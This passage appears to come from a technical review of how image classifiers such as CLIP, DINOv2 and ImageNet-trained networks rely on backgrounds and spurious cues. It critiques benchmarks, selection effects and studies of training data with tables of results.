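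Backgrounds generated from prompts with the class name were a poor test. CLIP models were on average 3.8 points more accurate on them than on the original photographs. Malik and colleagues covered the objects to see what the backgrounds alone revealed. CLIP models identified the covered object for 20.1% of the original backgrounds and 34.6% of the generated ones. For DINOv2, the share rose from 39.0% to 54.7%. The generator had evidently drawn parts of the object, or things that go with it, outside the mask. With colourful backgrounds, the shares fell to about 6% for CLIP and 5% for DINOv2.

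The objects' outlines also changed. When the segmentation program ran again on the edited pictures, its new outline overlapped the old one by at least 80% in 89.7% of pictures with coloured backgrounds, but in only 64.9% of pictures with backgrounds generated from the class name. Some objects had probably grown beyond their masks, although Malik and colleagues had tried to limit this by enlarging the masks slightly and leaving out most small objects.

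Backgrounds made from captions resemble the original scene, so they can serve as a rough control for the editing itself. The next table compares them with a "vivid colorful background" for a smaller and a larger version of DeiT, ConvNeXt, DINOv2, CLIP and EVA-CLIP (a family of CLIP models with improved training).

| Model | Unedited | Caption | Colourful | Drop, caption to colourful (points) | Log-odds difference |
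|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeiT-T | 96.4% | 89.3% | 81.0% | 8.4 | 0.68 |
| DeiT-B | 99.4% | 95.1% | 91.1% | 4.0 | 0.63 |
| ConvNeXt-T | 99.1% | 94.6% | 92.1% | 2.5 | 0.41 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 99.4% | 95.5% | 93.6% | 1.9 | 0.37 |
| DINOv2 ViT-S | 96.8% | 89.2% | 83.9% | 5.4 | 0.47 |
| DINOv2 ViT-L | 98.6% | 94.3% | 93.3% | 1.0 | 0.18 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 75.6% | 69.3% | 53.0% | 16.3 | 0.69 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 88.6% | 79.1% | 71.4% | 7.7 | 0.41 |
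| EVA-CLIP B/16 | 90.2% | 81.9% | 76.2% | 5.6 | 0.34 |
| EVA-CLIP E/14+ | 95.8% | 88.7% | 88.3% | 0.4 | 0.03 |

Larger models lost less in every family, and for DINOv2, CLIP and EVA-CLIP the log-odds difference also clearly shrank. This is better evidence for an effect of size than ImageNet-E gives, but it depends on the starting point. Measured from unedited photographs, the log-odds difference was no smaller for the larger CLIP model (1.14, against 1.01 for the smaller one) or the larger EVA-CLIP model (1.11, against 1.06). A scene made from a caption may also contain other nameable things that distract a model. A colourful pattern contains few of these and, like added noise, mainly tests whether a model can do without the usual background.

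The wording of the text prompts explains part of the accuracy loss for zero-shot models. When Malik and colleagues changed the prompts to mention the background, as in "a photo of a fish in the vivid colorful background", the accuracy of EVA-CLIP E/14+ on colourful backgrounds rose from 88.3% to 93.0%. They take this as evidence that unwanted extra objects did not cause the errors. More directly, it shows that over half of the original drop came from a mismatch between the image and the prompt.

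### Choosing pictures by what models get right or wrong

Malik and colleagues selected photographs that seven ImageNet classifiers usually recognised, then tested the same seven classifiers on them. This exaggerates the classifiers' losses. Suppose a classifier always gets 70% of photographs right and has an even chance on another 20%, so it gets 80% right overall. If the test keeps only the photographs it got right, its starting accuracy is 100%. An edit that redraws a few irrelevant details gives it a new even chance on the uncertain photographs, which make up an eighth of the set, so its accuracy falls to about 94% even if it ignores backgrounds. Selection could therefore account for a loss as large as the 6.1 points the seven classifiers lost on average with caption backgrounds. It is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because CLIP models, which were not used in the selection, lost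 6.9 points.

Adversarial backgrounds, made by adjusting the prompt and the picture until a ResNet-50 gave a wrong answer, reduced that network's accuracy on 1,000 photographs from 98.5% to 2.0%. On the same pictures, accuracy fell from 99.0% to 42.5% for ConvNeXt-B, from 91.7% to 64.2% on average for the EVA-CLIP models, and from 98.1% to 80.9% for the larger DINOv2 model. These models' smaller drops may mean that they rely less on backgrounds, or only that their weaknesses differ from the ResNet-50's.

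*ImageNet-D* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) used Stable Diffusion to generate whole scenes from prompts such as "A backpack in the wheat field", combining 113 kinds of object with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials. Before filtering, a CLIP ViT-L/14 recognised 95.8% of the objects with varied backgrounds, compared with 74.6% on ImageNet photographs. The dataset kept only pictures that three CLIP models and an ImageNet ResNet-50 all got wrong. After people checked that these pictures showed the intended object, 4,835 remained, of which 3,764 vary the background.

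On the background pictures, seven ImageNet classifiers scored between 6.6% and 12.4%, and three CLIP models that had no part in the selection scored between 18.7% and 21.5%. Zhang and colleagues present the fall from ImageNet accuracy, up to about 60 points, as a measure of robustness. But they also applied the same selection to ordinary ImageNet photographs, and accuracy fell even further:

| Model | All ImageNet photographs | Photographs the selecting models got wrong | ImageNet-D |
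|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0% | 11.1% | 21.9% |
| LLaVA | 79.3% | 41.4% | 49.7% |
| MiniGPT-4 | 88.8% | 65.2% | 72.0% |

Selection alone can therefore produce scores this low, even if the background doesn't change. The two chat models only had to choose between the right answer and the wrong one that CLIP scored highest, so LLaVA's score on ImageNet-D was no better than guessing.

The CLIP models outperform ImageNet classifiers even though the test pictures were chosen because other CLIP models got them wrong, which should put CLIP models at a disadvantage. Stable Diffusion's pictures may suit CLIP models because it interprets prompts with a CLIP-style text network. The look of generated images is also unfamiliar to ImageNet classifiers. When Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on generated pictures that were easy for the models used to select the test set, its accuracy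 on ImageNet-D rose from 8.6% to 27.9%. Fine-tuning on ImageNet photographs raised it only to 10.4%. The generated pictures also showed more varied combinations of objects and scenes, so familiarity with the generator's style may not explain the whole gain.

Larger models did not consistently do better on ImageNet-D. On the background pictures, ViT-L/16 scored 7.7% and the smaller ViT-B/16 scored 10.5%, but the larger model was also less accurate on ImageNet. Pretraining ConvNeXt on the larger ImageNet-22k dataset improved its score, most of all on backgrounds.

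### Gradual changes in weather and style

Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues (2025), in *CNS-Bench*, used a generator to change pictures gradually. For each combination of 100 ImageNet classes and 14 changes, they trained a small set of extra weights that turns, say, a picture of a fox into a picture of a fox in heavy snow. Adding these weights to Stable Diffusion's own with a multiplier between 0 and 2.5 controls the strength:

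new weights = original weights + s · extra weights.

The extra weights are active only during the last 75% of the denoising steps, after the generator has set the layout. A classifier's failure point for a picture is the lowest multiplier at which it misclassifies that picture.

None of the 14 changes affects the background alone. Eight are styles, such as cartoon or tattoo, and six are kinds of weather or dust, which also cover the object. The results therefore provide little evidence about background reliance, but they show how filtering affects a comparison.

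Strong changes sometimes destroy the object, so Dünkel and colleagues discard a picture if at least two of four similarity checks fail. In a test on pictures that people had labelled, this filter removed 88% of those that no longer showed the object and 12% of those that still did. A simpler filter based only on CLIP's match between picture and text removed 36% of the pictures that still showed the object, mostly hard ones, and made a ResNet-50 look more robust than it was. In a final check of 300 pictures, people found that 1% did not show the right object.

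Even with few bad pictures, the comparison may be unfair to some models, because all four checks use CLIP or DINOv2 and so probably discard good pictures that those two find difficult. CLIP and DINOv2 both did well. Averaged over all 14 changes, a CLIP ViT-B/16 fell from 87% to 81% at the highest strength, while an ImageNet classifier with the same design and starting accuracy fell to 69%. Because the two started at the same accuracy, the ceiling can't explain this gap, but the filter and the generator's CLIP-style text network may both have helped CLIP.

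Larger models also lost less accuracy when the pictures were changed. Between no change and the strongest change, the accuracy of DINOv2 fell by 11 points for the small model and 6 for the large one, both from 92%. But Dünkel and colleagues attribute the advantage of size to better accuracy on ordinary images. Among the DeiT3 transformers, the correlation between size and accuracy on changed pictures became negative (−0.36) once they controlled for accuracy on ordinary images. That conclusion depends on which ordinary images are used. The smallest and largest DeiT3 models differ by almost four points on ImageNet photographs, but both recognise 92% of the unchanged generated pictures. From that shared starting point, the smallest lost 15 points and the largest lost 11.

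## Which background features do models use, and do different models use the same ones?

Image classifiers depend heavily on some background features and hardly at all on others, and models trained on ImageNet mostly depend on the same ones. In *Spuriosity Rankings* (2022), Wang, Moayeri and colleagues measured how much accuracy 89 models lost in each class when the usual background cues were missing. These losses had an average correlation of 0.69 between pairs of models, and zero-shot CLIP models were least like the rest. This suggests the cues come mainly from the training images, although some of the agreement may be due to the small number of test photographs.

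The average drop in accuracy when backgrounds change, or background gap, does not show which features a model uses. Two models can both have a gap of 5 points even if one loses 5 points in every class and the other loses 50 points in a tenth of the classes and nothing in the rest. Li's hard pairing also lowered the accuracy of classifiers that were not used to choose it, which suggests that models share some of these weak points.

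### Noise on the object or on the background

Moayeri and colleagues built the RIVAL10 dataset to measure how much a model uses each part of a photograph. It contains 26,484 ImageNet photographs in ten classes, such as bird, ship and truck. Annotators outlined each object, recorded which of 18 attributes it had, such as a beak, wings or wheels, and outlined each of those attributes separately.

The researchers used the object outlines to add noise to the object or the background alone, then calculated relative foreground sensitivity (RFS):

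RFS = (a_b − a_f) / (2 · min(ā, 1 − ā)),

where a_b is the accuracy with noise on the background, a_f the accuracy with noise on the object, and ā the average of the two. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time with noisy backgrounds and 60% with noisy objects. The average is 70%, and with that average the two accuracies could differ by at most 60 points (100% and 40%). The actual difference is 20 points, so the RFS is 0.33. A negative score means that noise on the background does more harm than noise on the object.

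Dividing by the largest possible difference overcorrects for the ceiling on accuracy. Accuracies of 62.2% and 37.8% differ by 1.00 in log-odds, as do 92.4% and 81.8%, but the first pair gives an RFS of 0.24 and the second gives 0.41. The same happens near the floor. A model that noise affects very little or very much can therefore seem to rely more on the object than one that it affects moderately.

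Moayeri and colleagues trained a linear probe on each network for the ten classes and tested it at seven noise levels. The main results were:

- Transformers sometimes had a lower RFS than ResNets when the noise was weak. As the noise grew, the transformers' RFS rose, while that of the ResNets stayed about the same.
- Contrastive training, with CLIP or with SimCLR (a method that compares two views of a photograph), generally lowered RFS.
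- DeiT transformers, which had less training data and heavier augmentation, had a much lower RFS than standard vision transformers.
- Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest RFS of all, much lower than ordinary ResNets.

The last result surprised the researchers because earlier work had linked vulnerability to adversarially altered images with reliance on backgrounds. Lower accuracy probably doesn't explain it. A ResNet-50 trained on only small adversarial alterations recognised 97.3% of the objects when no noise was added, close to the 99.1% of an ordinary ResNet-50, and the size of the training alterations hardly affected RFS.

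The same amount of noise per pixel changes a large region more in total than a small one. Moayeri and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the total noise held constant and found nearly identical trends.

Reliance on the background also varied by class. For ships and birds, noise on the background often harmed performance more than noise on the object. Heat maps of the pixels that most affected the answer highlighted water and coasts for ships, and twigs, branches and bird feeders for birds. Standard vision transformers, however, relied mainly on the object in every class.

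### Finding the features inside a network

Noise over a whole background cannot show which part of it a model uses. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Salient ImageNet*, searched for individual cues inside a network:

1. They took an adversarially trained ResNet-50, because the internal features of such networks tend to match things that people can recognise. Its last layer before the class scores describes each image with 2,048 numbers, called features.
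2. For each class, they multiplied a feature's average value by its weight in the class score. They kept the five features with the largest products, which contribute most to the network's choice of that class.
3. They showed workers the five images in which each feature was strongest, heat maps of where it was active, and copies of the images altered to strengthen it.
4. Five workers decided whether the feature was part of the main object, a separate object or the background. If most chose one of the last two, the feature counted as spurious. Otherwise it counted as "core".
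5. For each feature, the researchers then collected the 65 training images of the class in which it was strongest, and used the heat maps as masks for adding noise.

The workers judged 160 of the 1,160 features, five for each of 232 classes, to be spurious. For "space bar", "miniskirt" and "seat belt", all five were spurious. The clearest example is "drake", a male duck. An ordinary ResNet-50 recognised 95.4% of the drakes, but noise on any spurious feature, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on a core feature, such as the head, lowered it by at most 4.6 points. Using such cues is not always a mistake, because a flame can hide the match it burns on and is then good evidence of a match.

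*Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the search to all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found 630 spurious features in 357 of them. It also tested 42 models by adding noise either to the core regions or to everything else, and scored them with the RFS formula. Convolutional networks averaged 0.41 and transformers 0.23, and zero-shot CLIP transformers scored lowest. Adversarial training lowered the score of ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38. EfficientNet-B4 and Inception-V4, two convolutional networks with almost the same ordinary accuracy, differed by 9.2 points when the noise covered everything outside the core regions.

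Singla and colleagues conclude that transformers rely more on spurious features, but this result may be partly due to the formula, which favours models with very high or very low accuracy. Transformers generally tolerated noise better than ResNets on RIVAL10, so their average accuracies under noise probably differ. On ImageNet-9, where backgrounds change without added noise, neither architecture consistently did better.

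They also trained ResNet-50 networks with noise added outside the core regions in some batches, and with a penalty when pixels there affected the loss. This raised accuracy on images with such noise from 52.0% to 63.9% without reducing accuracy on unaltered images. A network trained on the same photographs can therefore learn to depend less on these cues if its training also includes the object's location.

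### Sorting photographs by the strength of a cue

Wang, Moayeri and colleagues used the 630 spurious features to sort unedited photographs. If a class has n spurious features and rᵢ(x) is the value of feature i in image x, the image's "spuriosity" is

(1/n) Σᵢ (rᵢ(x) − μᵢ)/σᵢ,

where μᵢ and σᵢ are the feature's mean and standard deviation within the class. Otters in rippling water score high, for example, and otters on land score low. The researchers then subtracted a model's accuracy on the ten lowest-scoring validation photographs of a class from its accuracy on the ten highest-scoring ones.

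All 89 models were less accurate without the cues, by 10 to 30 points on average. The variance in these gaps was 3.1 times as large between classes as between models. Wang, Moayeri and colleagues concluded from this and the correlation of 0.69 that the spurious cues a model uses depend much more on its training data than on its architecture or training method.

Both figures probably make the pattern look stronger than it is. A class's gap depends on only 20 photographs, while a model's average gap depends on more than 7,000, so chance makes the class figures vary more. The models also all classified the same 20 photographs of each class, so if the otters on land happen to be blurry or partly hidden, every model will have a large gap for otters, whether or not it relies on water. Splitting each class into random groups of ten would show how much agreement comes from chance differences between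 photographs.

A second test avoids this problem by comparing each photograph with an edited copy. The researchers removed the colour, blurred the details or rotated small patches in the region where a feature was active, then measured the change in accuracy. Across all 5,000 pairs of class and feature, the changes in accuracy for a ResNet-50 and a small DeiT had a correlation of 0.72, despite their different architectures. However, only 630 of the pairs involve spurious features, so the correlation mostly reflects how the models use parts of objects.

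In 15.7% of the classes, models did worse when the cue was present. Accuracy on car wheels was 54.2 points lower in the photographs with the strongest cue, the body of the car. Cars have ImageNet classes of their own, so "sports car" may be a correct label for such a photograph. In the five classes with the largest drops, 80% of the photographs with strong cues contained objects from several classes, compared with 8% of those with weak cues. Nearly two thirds of the spurious features are core features of another class. For example, flowers are spurious for "monarch butterfly" and core for "daisy".

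Zero-shot CLIP models had the least similar pattern of gaps. They also had positive effective robustness, which here means they did better without the cues than their accuracy with them predicted. Most of this advantage disappeared when researchers kept the CLIP image network and trained a final layer on ImageNet. Training on ImageNet labels may therefore make a model rely more on the cues. But zero-shot CLIP also classifies images using class names instead of a trained final layer, so its training images aren't the only possible reason for the difference.

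Retraining the final layer can also remove much of the reliance. The researchers did this in five models, using the 100 training photographs with the weakest cues in each of the 357 classes. The gap shrank by 10 to 20 points, to below 5, and overall accuracy fell by 1 to 3 points. Retraining on random photographs did not close the gap. The models had evidently learned to recognise the objects, but their final layers also gave weight to the cues.

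### Photographs of the cue without the object

In *Spurious Features Everywhere*, Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022) looked for cues strong enough to make a model predict a class when the object is absent. They also started from an adversarially trained ResNet-50, but searched for combinations of features that vary together within a class, which separates subgroups of the training images. For example, bird feeders are fully visible in about 15% of the hummingbird photographs and partly visible in another 15%.

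A program showed what each combination represents by changing a plain grey image until the combination was strongly active. If the resulting image showed a feeder without a bird and the network still classified it as "hummingbird", the feeder was probably a harmful cue. One researcher checked ten combinations per class, which took about 13 hours for all of ImageNet. After a second person checked them, 322 spurious features in 233 classes remained.

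Neuhaus and colleagues built a test set, Spurious ImageNet, covering 100 of these features. For each feature, they collected 75 real photographs that show the cue but not the object, such as graffiti without freight cars or eucalyptus without koalas. Some photographs show another ImageNet class, such as bees on a feeder, which four classifiers labelled "hummingbird".

The score for each class is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random photograph of the real object gets a higher probability for the class than a random photograph of the cue alone. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5. The table shows the average over the 100 classes.

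| Model | Training data before any fine-tuning | ImageNet accuracy | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained | ImageNet-1k | 57.4% | 0.630 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-1k | 84.8% | 0.803 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-1k | 81.1% | 0.850 |
| VOLO-D5 (a transformer) | ImageNet-1k | 87.1% | 0.882 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet-21k | 87.0% | 0.910 |
| ViT-B | ImageNet-21k | 86.0% | 0.917 |
| ConvNeXt-L, CLIP | LAION-2B | 87.8% | 0.879 |
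| ViT-L/14, CLIP | LAION-2B | 88.2% | 0.912 |

Pretraining on ImageNet-21k helped both ConvNeXt-L and ViT-B. Better object recognition could explain part of this, because it also raises the AUC. But ConvNeXt-L with this pretraining outscored VOLO-D5, which was just as accurate on ImageNet, even though the choice of test photographs may have put ConvNeXt-L at a disadvantage. The test set contains only photographs that at least two of four classifiers got wrong, and one of the four was a smaller ConvNeXt.

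A likely reason for the improvement is that ImageNet-21k has labels for bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus, so a network has to learn to tell a feeder from a hummingbird. Two billion captioned web images gave no further improvement. Even with the larger collection, models still relied strongly on flags for "flagpole" and on shop fronts for "bookshop".

Neuhaus and colleagues also developed a fix that needs no retraining. A class score is a sum of contributions, so they removed the positive contribution of each spurious feature. The AUC of the adversarially trained ResNet-50 rose from 0.630 to 0.763, while its ImageNet accuracy fell by 0.6 points. Some of the lost answers had been correct only because of the spurious feature, since cropping had removed the object from the photograph. The gains were much smaller for the more accurate models, at most 0.025 among those in the table.

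These models are now dated, but later work has found the same cues. *"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) describes an automatic search inside an ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16, with no human annotation. For the two classes examined, the search found graffiti for "freight car" and bird feeders for "hummingbird".

### The components of CLIP

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, looked for unexpected cues inside CLIP models. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites the numbers describing an image as a sum of a few components:

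x = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ + b + ε.

Here vⱼ is the direction of component j, aⱼ its strength in this image, b a constant and ε the remaining error. The autoencoder had 30,000 components, of which at most 64 were active in any one image. If y is the image's similarity to a class name, the contribution of component j is approximately

Rⱼ = aⱼ · ∂y/∂aⱼ,

which estimates how much the similarity would fall if the component were absent.

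The researchers looked for images from other classes that a ViT-B/16 matched closely to a given class name. They flagged a component if its contribution was more than three standard deviations above its average for real members of the class, then checked the flagged cases by hand. Of the 232 cases they kept, only 57 involved spurious correlations. Another 76 came from words with several meanings, such as "crane", 78 from compound nouns, such as "Egyptian cat", and 21 from text in the picture.

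Dreyer and colleagues then added 50 cues from Neuhaus and colleagues and tested whether CLIP models could tell real members of a class from these misleading images. Larger models did consistently better, but they were also better at telling members of a class from ordinary images of other classes, so the gain may reflect better recognition in general. The cases came from the ViT-B/16's errors, which puts that model at a disadvantage, and the largest model was also trained on different data. The comparison suggests that larger CLIP models reject more misleading images, but it does not show that they give the cues less weight.

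CLIP was more robust to spurious correlations when it matched images to class names than when a linear classifier was trained on ImageNet using the same image network. This agrees with the effect that Wang, Moayeri and colleagues reported for a new final layer. But part of the difference may arise because Neuhaus and colleagues used cues they had found in ImageNet-trained networks. More detailed class descriptions raised the AUC by 0.135 for ambiguous words but left it unchanged for spurious correlations, so unclear names do not explain the spurious correlations.

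A final layer can also pick up new cues from other datasets. Dreyer and colleagues trained a linear classifier to detect melanoma, a skin cancer, using a CLIP model for skin images. The classifier associated reddish backgrounds with lesions that were not melanoma. When the researchers made the images redder, accuracy on melanomas fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. This also reddened the lesions themselves, so the background may not account for the whole change. Randomly varying the redness in the image representations during training reduced the drop in melanoma accuracy from about 21 percentage points to 5.

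### What these searches can miss

Singla and Feizi's list of ImageNet cues and Neuhaus and colleagues' list each come from one adversarially trained ResNet-50. RIVAL10 suggests that such networks rely on backgrounds unusually heavily, so the lists may include cues that matter less to other models. They will also leave out any cue that this kind of network doesn't use. Tests based on the lists may exaggerate how much adversarially trained models in particular rely on backgrounds. RIVAL10 is better evidence about adversarial training because people drew its outlines, which avoids this problem.

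The search method also affects which cues are found. Singla and Feizi's method, which examines single features, did not identify bird feeders as a cue for hummingbirds. Neuhaus and colleagues found that the strongest single features of a class often represent nearly the same group of images. They found fewer cues overall than Singla and Feizi, partly because they required the cue to appear without the object. Both teams checked only the top five or ten candidates for each class.

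Heat maps can mislead the people who judge them. One map covered both a cougar and the wires in front of it, and only the altered image showed that the feature was the wires. Workers later checked whether each feature's heat maps marked the same thing across many images, and they confirmed 96.5% of the core features but only 86.8% of the spurious ones. Singla and Feizi add that their approach may miss cues without a definite location, such as a person's gender.

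Sparse autoencoders do not depend on an ImageNet network, but people still have to interpret their components. Dreyer and colleagues found that the images that most strongly activated a component usually had little visible in common. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) points out that the usual measures of sparse autoencoders do not directly test whether a component corresponds to a meaningful concept.

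## Do the gains from scale come from less context use or from wider training data?

Wider training data probably explains part of the gains, but existing experiments can't show how much. Researchers trained a model without the sketches in CLIP's training data and found that CLIP's high accuracy on sketches depends largely on them. Nobody appears to have run this kind of test at web scale for unusual combinations of object and background. The closest experiments use small collections of computer-rendered animals. In one, networks trained from scratch failed almost completely on new pairings of animal and background. Pretrained networks did much better, perhaps because their earlier training data included similar pairings.

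### Three explanations and their predictions

A larger model may recognise more polar bears on grass than a smaller one for any of three reasons. It may give the grass less weight. It may recognise polar bears better while still treating the grass as equally strong evidence against them. Or its training data may cover more of the combinations of animal and background in the test, such as polar bears on grass.

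The table uses the earlier additive example, in which the object contributes *a* to the log-odds and the background contributes *b*. The smaller model has a = 3 and b = 1. Each larger model differs from it in one respect, by just enough to reach 92.4% on the unusual combinations in its training data. The figures in brackets are differences in log-odds from matching backgrounds.

| Model | Matching background | Unusual pair, in the larger models' training data | Unusual pair, in no training data | Background alone |
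|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 98.2% | 88.1% (2.0) | 88.1% (2.0) | 73.1% |
| Less background weight (b = 0.5) | 97.1% | 92.4% (1.0) | 92.4% (1.0) | 62.2% |
| Stronger object evidence (a = 3.5) | 98.9% | 92.4% (2.0) | 92.4% (2.0) | 73.1% |
| Wider coverage | 98.2% | 92.4% (1.5) | 88.1% (2.0) | 73.1% |

An ordinary test on unusual backgrounds can't distinguish the three larger models. The log-odds difference identifies the model with stronger object evidence, because for that model it stays at 2.0. But the difference falls both when a model gives the background less weight and when its training data covers more object-background pairs, and only tests on pairs that the training data certainly lacks can distinguish these two causes.

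Accuracy on backgrounds alone is weaker evidence, because a real network could recognise an empty snowfield and still ignore the snow behind a clearly visible bear. Xiao and colleagues' better networks are slightly more accurate on backgrounds alone, but they may still give the background less weight when the object is visible.

Wider data coverage can also make a model rely less on the background. If the training data shows each animal on many backgrounds, the background predicts the label less well, so training rewards the network less for using it. The benefit would then extend to animal-background pairs missing from the data. On CounterAnimal, the harder backgrounds were usually also rarer in web data, which fits the coverage explanation, but nobody has tested this by adding or removing those pairs and retraining the models.

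### Which part of CLIP's training makes it robust?

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) examines five possible causes of CLIP's effective robustness, which is how far its accuracy on shifted images exceeds what its ImageNet accuracy predicts.

| Possible cause | Comparison | Effect on effective robustness |
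|---|---|---|
| Number of training images | random subsets of the same data, in earlier studies | none |
| Captions during training | captions or class labels for the same photographs | none |
| Phrases used at test time | over a hundred experiments with different phrases and class names | no more than lower accuracy would produce |
| Contrastive loss | several contrastive methods, trained on ImageNet images | little or none |
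| Choice of training images | ImageNet or the web collection YFCC-15M | large |

To test whether training on captions improves robustness, Fang and colleagues recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 ImageNet photographs from the photo-sharing site Flickr. They trained a CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image network on these captions, and the same network on the class labels. The caption model reached 31.5% accuracy on ImageNet and the label model 48.7%, but the relationship between standard accuracy and accuracy on shifted test sets was about the same for both. Neither was nearly as robust as OpenAI's CLIP models.

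They also trained a vision transformer on YFCC-15M with hardly any language. They first trained it on the images alone, using SimCLR, then fine-tuned it on the 1.7 million images whose captions contained exactly one ImageNet class name, with that name as the label. Its accuracy was 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions. Its effective robustness was similar to CLIP's.

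These comparisons are good evidence that the images matter more than the captions or the loss, but they do not show which property of the images matters, because YFCC-15M differs from ImageNet in style, viewpoint, choice of objects and background. ObjectNet is the only shifted test set that deliberately varies the background, and it varies other properties too. Shi and colleagues later showed that the apparent advantage also depends on using ImageNet as the standard test.

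Representing more visual concepts does not seem to explain CLIP's robustness. In *Interpreting CLIP*, Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023) found that robust CLIP models represent more distinct concepts than ImageNet classifiers do. But the CLIP models that Fang and colleagues trained on captioned ImageNet photographs also represent more concepts than those classifiers, and they are not robust.

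### Near-copies of the test images

Web collections may contain near-copies of the test images, which would be the narrowest form of coverage. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) removed these near-copies and trained CLIP again. They started with 201 million images, combining a deduplicated LAION-400M with the ImageNet training photographs. For each test image, they found the most similar ImageNet training photograph and deleted every web image that was more similar than that. They measured similarity with an existing CLIP model.

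They repeated this for each test set, each time training a new ViT-B/32 with the same procedure. The number of training images fell by at most about 4%.

| Test set | Web images removed | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8,342,783 | 50.2% | 44.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 5,735,749 | 72.9% | 69.5% |
| ObjectNet | 266,025 | 44.0% | 43.7% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 274,325 | 59.7% | 59.8% |

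Near-copies helped CLIP with sketches but explain little of its advantage. Without them, CLIP still reached 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, whereas the trend line for ImageNet classifiers predicts only about 14% for a model with the same ImageNet accuracy.

The ObjectNet result is the most relevant to backgrounds, and the drop of 0.3 points could easily be chance. Accuracy on ObjectNet varied between 43.7% and 45.3% across the seven reduced training sets, most of which had nothing to do with ObjectNet. But this was a weak test of coverage because the method compares whole images. If a test image shows a kettle on a bed, a photograph of a different kettle on a different bed could stay in the training data. Mayilvahanan and colleagues point out the same limit for sketches. If the test image was a sketch of a dog, sketches of other animals remained, and CLIP might have combined what it learned from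 those with what it learned from photographs of dogs.

### Training without sketches

*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) later went further and removed the whole style. It found that at least 6.4% of the images left after the earlier removals were "renditions", such as sketches, paintings and cartoons. The researchers labelled 19,000 web images by hand, trained classifiers to tell photographs from renditions, and used them to select 57 million photographs and 16 million renditions.

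They then trained the same architecture on three collections of 57 million images and tested it on photographs and renditions, after cleaning the test sets in the same way.

| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million photographs and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

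Accuracy on renditions fell by more than half when the training data contained none. The relative drop was about the same for training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, so adding photographs did not make up for the missing renditions. More photographs did help somewhat, because a model trained on more of them needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

Much of the apparent robustness to style therefore comes from training data that includes those styles. The same result does not hold for backgrounds. On ObjectNet, ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A (photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified), the model trained only on photographs had about the same effective robustness as models trained on ordinary web images. Sketches therefore contributed little to CLIP's results on unusual photographs. The explanation must lie in the training photographs themselves, and their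 wider range of backgrounds is one of several possible explanations.

### Seeing a style with only some classes

In *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) asked whether CLIP can combine a known class with a known style if the two never occur together in training. They trained CLIP models with a ResNet-50 image network on photographs of every class plus a planned selection of other images. The training sets were similar in size, and every test used sketches of the same classes.

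| Images added to the photographs | Accuracy on the test sketches |
|---|---|
| none | 19.5% |
| other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| sketches of some other classes on the answer list | 19.2% |
| other styles, and sketches of some other classes on the answer list | 28.1% |
| sketches of objects not on the answer list | 27.1% |
| other styles, and sketches of objects not on the answer list | 36.9% |
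| other styles, and sketches of all classes | 44.3% |

Adding clip art, paintings and other styles to the training data helped, even without any sketches. Adding sketches of some classes on the answer list did not help with the other classes and slightly lowered accuracy. Kempf and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned to assign every sketch to one of the classes it had seen sketched. Replacing these sketches with sketches of objects outside the answer list, which could not create this shortcut, raised accuracy by about 8 to 9 points. However, the new sketches came from a different collection, so the choice of classes may not be the only reason for the gain.

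Kempf and colleagues varied style rather than background, but the same shortcut could arise with backgrounds. If new training data shows beaches only behind dogs and horses, a beach may become a cue for "dog" or "horse" and make the model worse at recognising cows on beaches. Wider coverage could therefore increase background reliance when it adds a background for only a few classes.

### Animals on new backgrounds

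Rendering images gives researchers exact control over the background. In *PUG*, Bordes, Shekhar and colleagues (2023) used the Unreal Engine, a program for making video games, to place 70 animals on 64 backgrounds. They also varied each animal's size and texture and the camera angle, producing 215,040 images.

Bordes and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on all the animals with 50 of the backgrounds, and it recognised 80% of the animals on the other 14. With only 30 backgrounds in training, it did much worse on the remaining 34. More backgrounds evidently helped, although they also added more images. When some of the animals were also shown on every background, accuracy fell for the other animals on the backgrounds withheld from them. The shortcut suggested by Kempf and colleagues would produce this drop, since those backgrounds now appeared in training with only a few animals. With textures,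 by contrast, showing at least ten animals in every texture improved accuracy on the other animals.

*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) compared the effect of adding more images with that of adding more varied combinations of attributes. The images vary in two attributes, such as shape and colour, each with *n* possible values. In training, each value appears with *k* values of the other attribute, and a ResNet-50 must then name both attributes in the combinations left out. With *n* = 3 and *k* = 1, quadrupling the number of training images left accuracy 60 to 80 percentage points lower on new combinations than on familiar ones.

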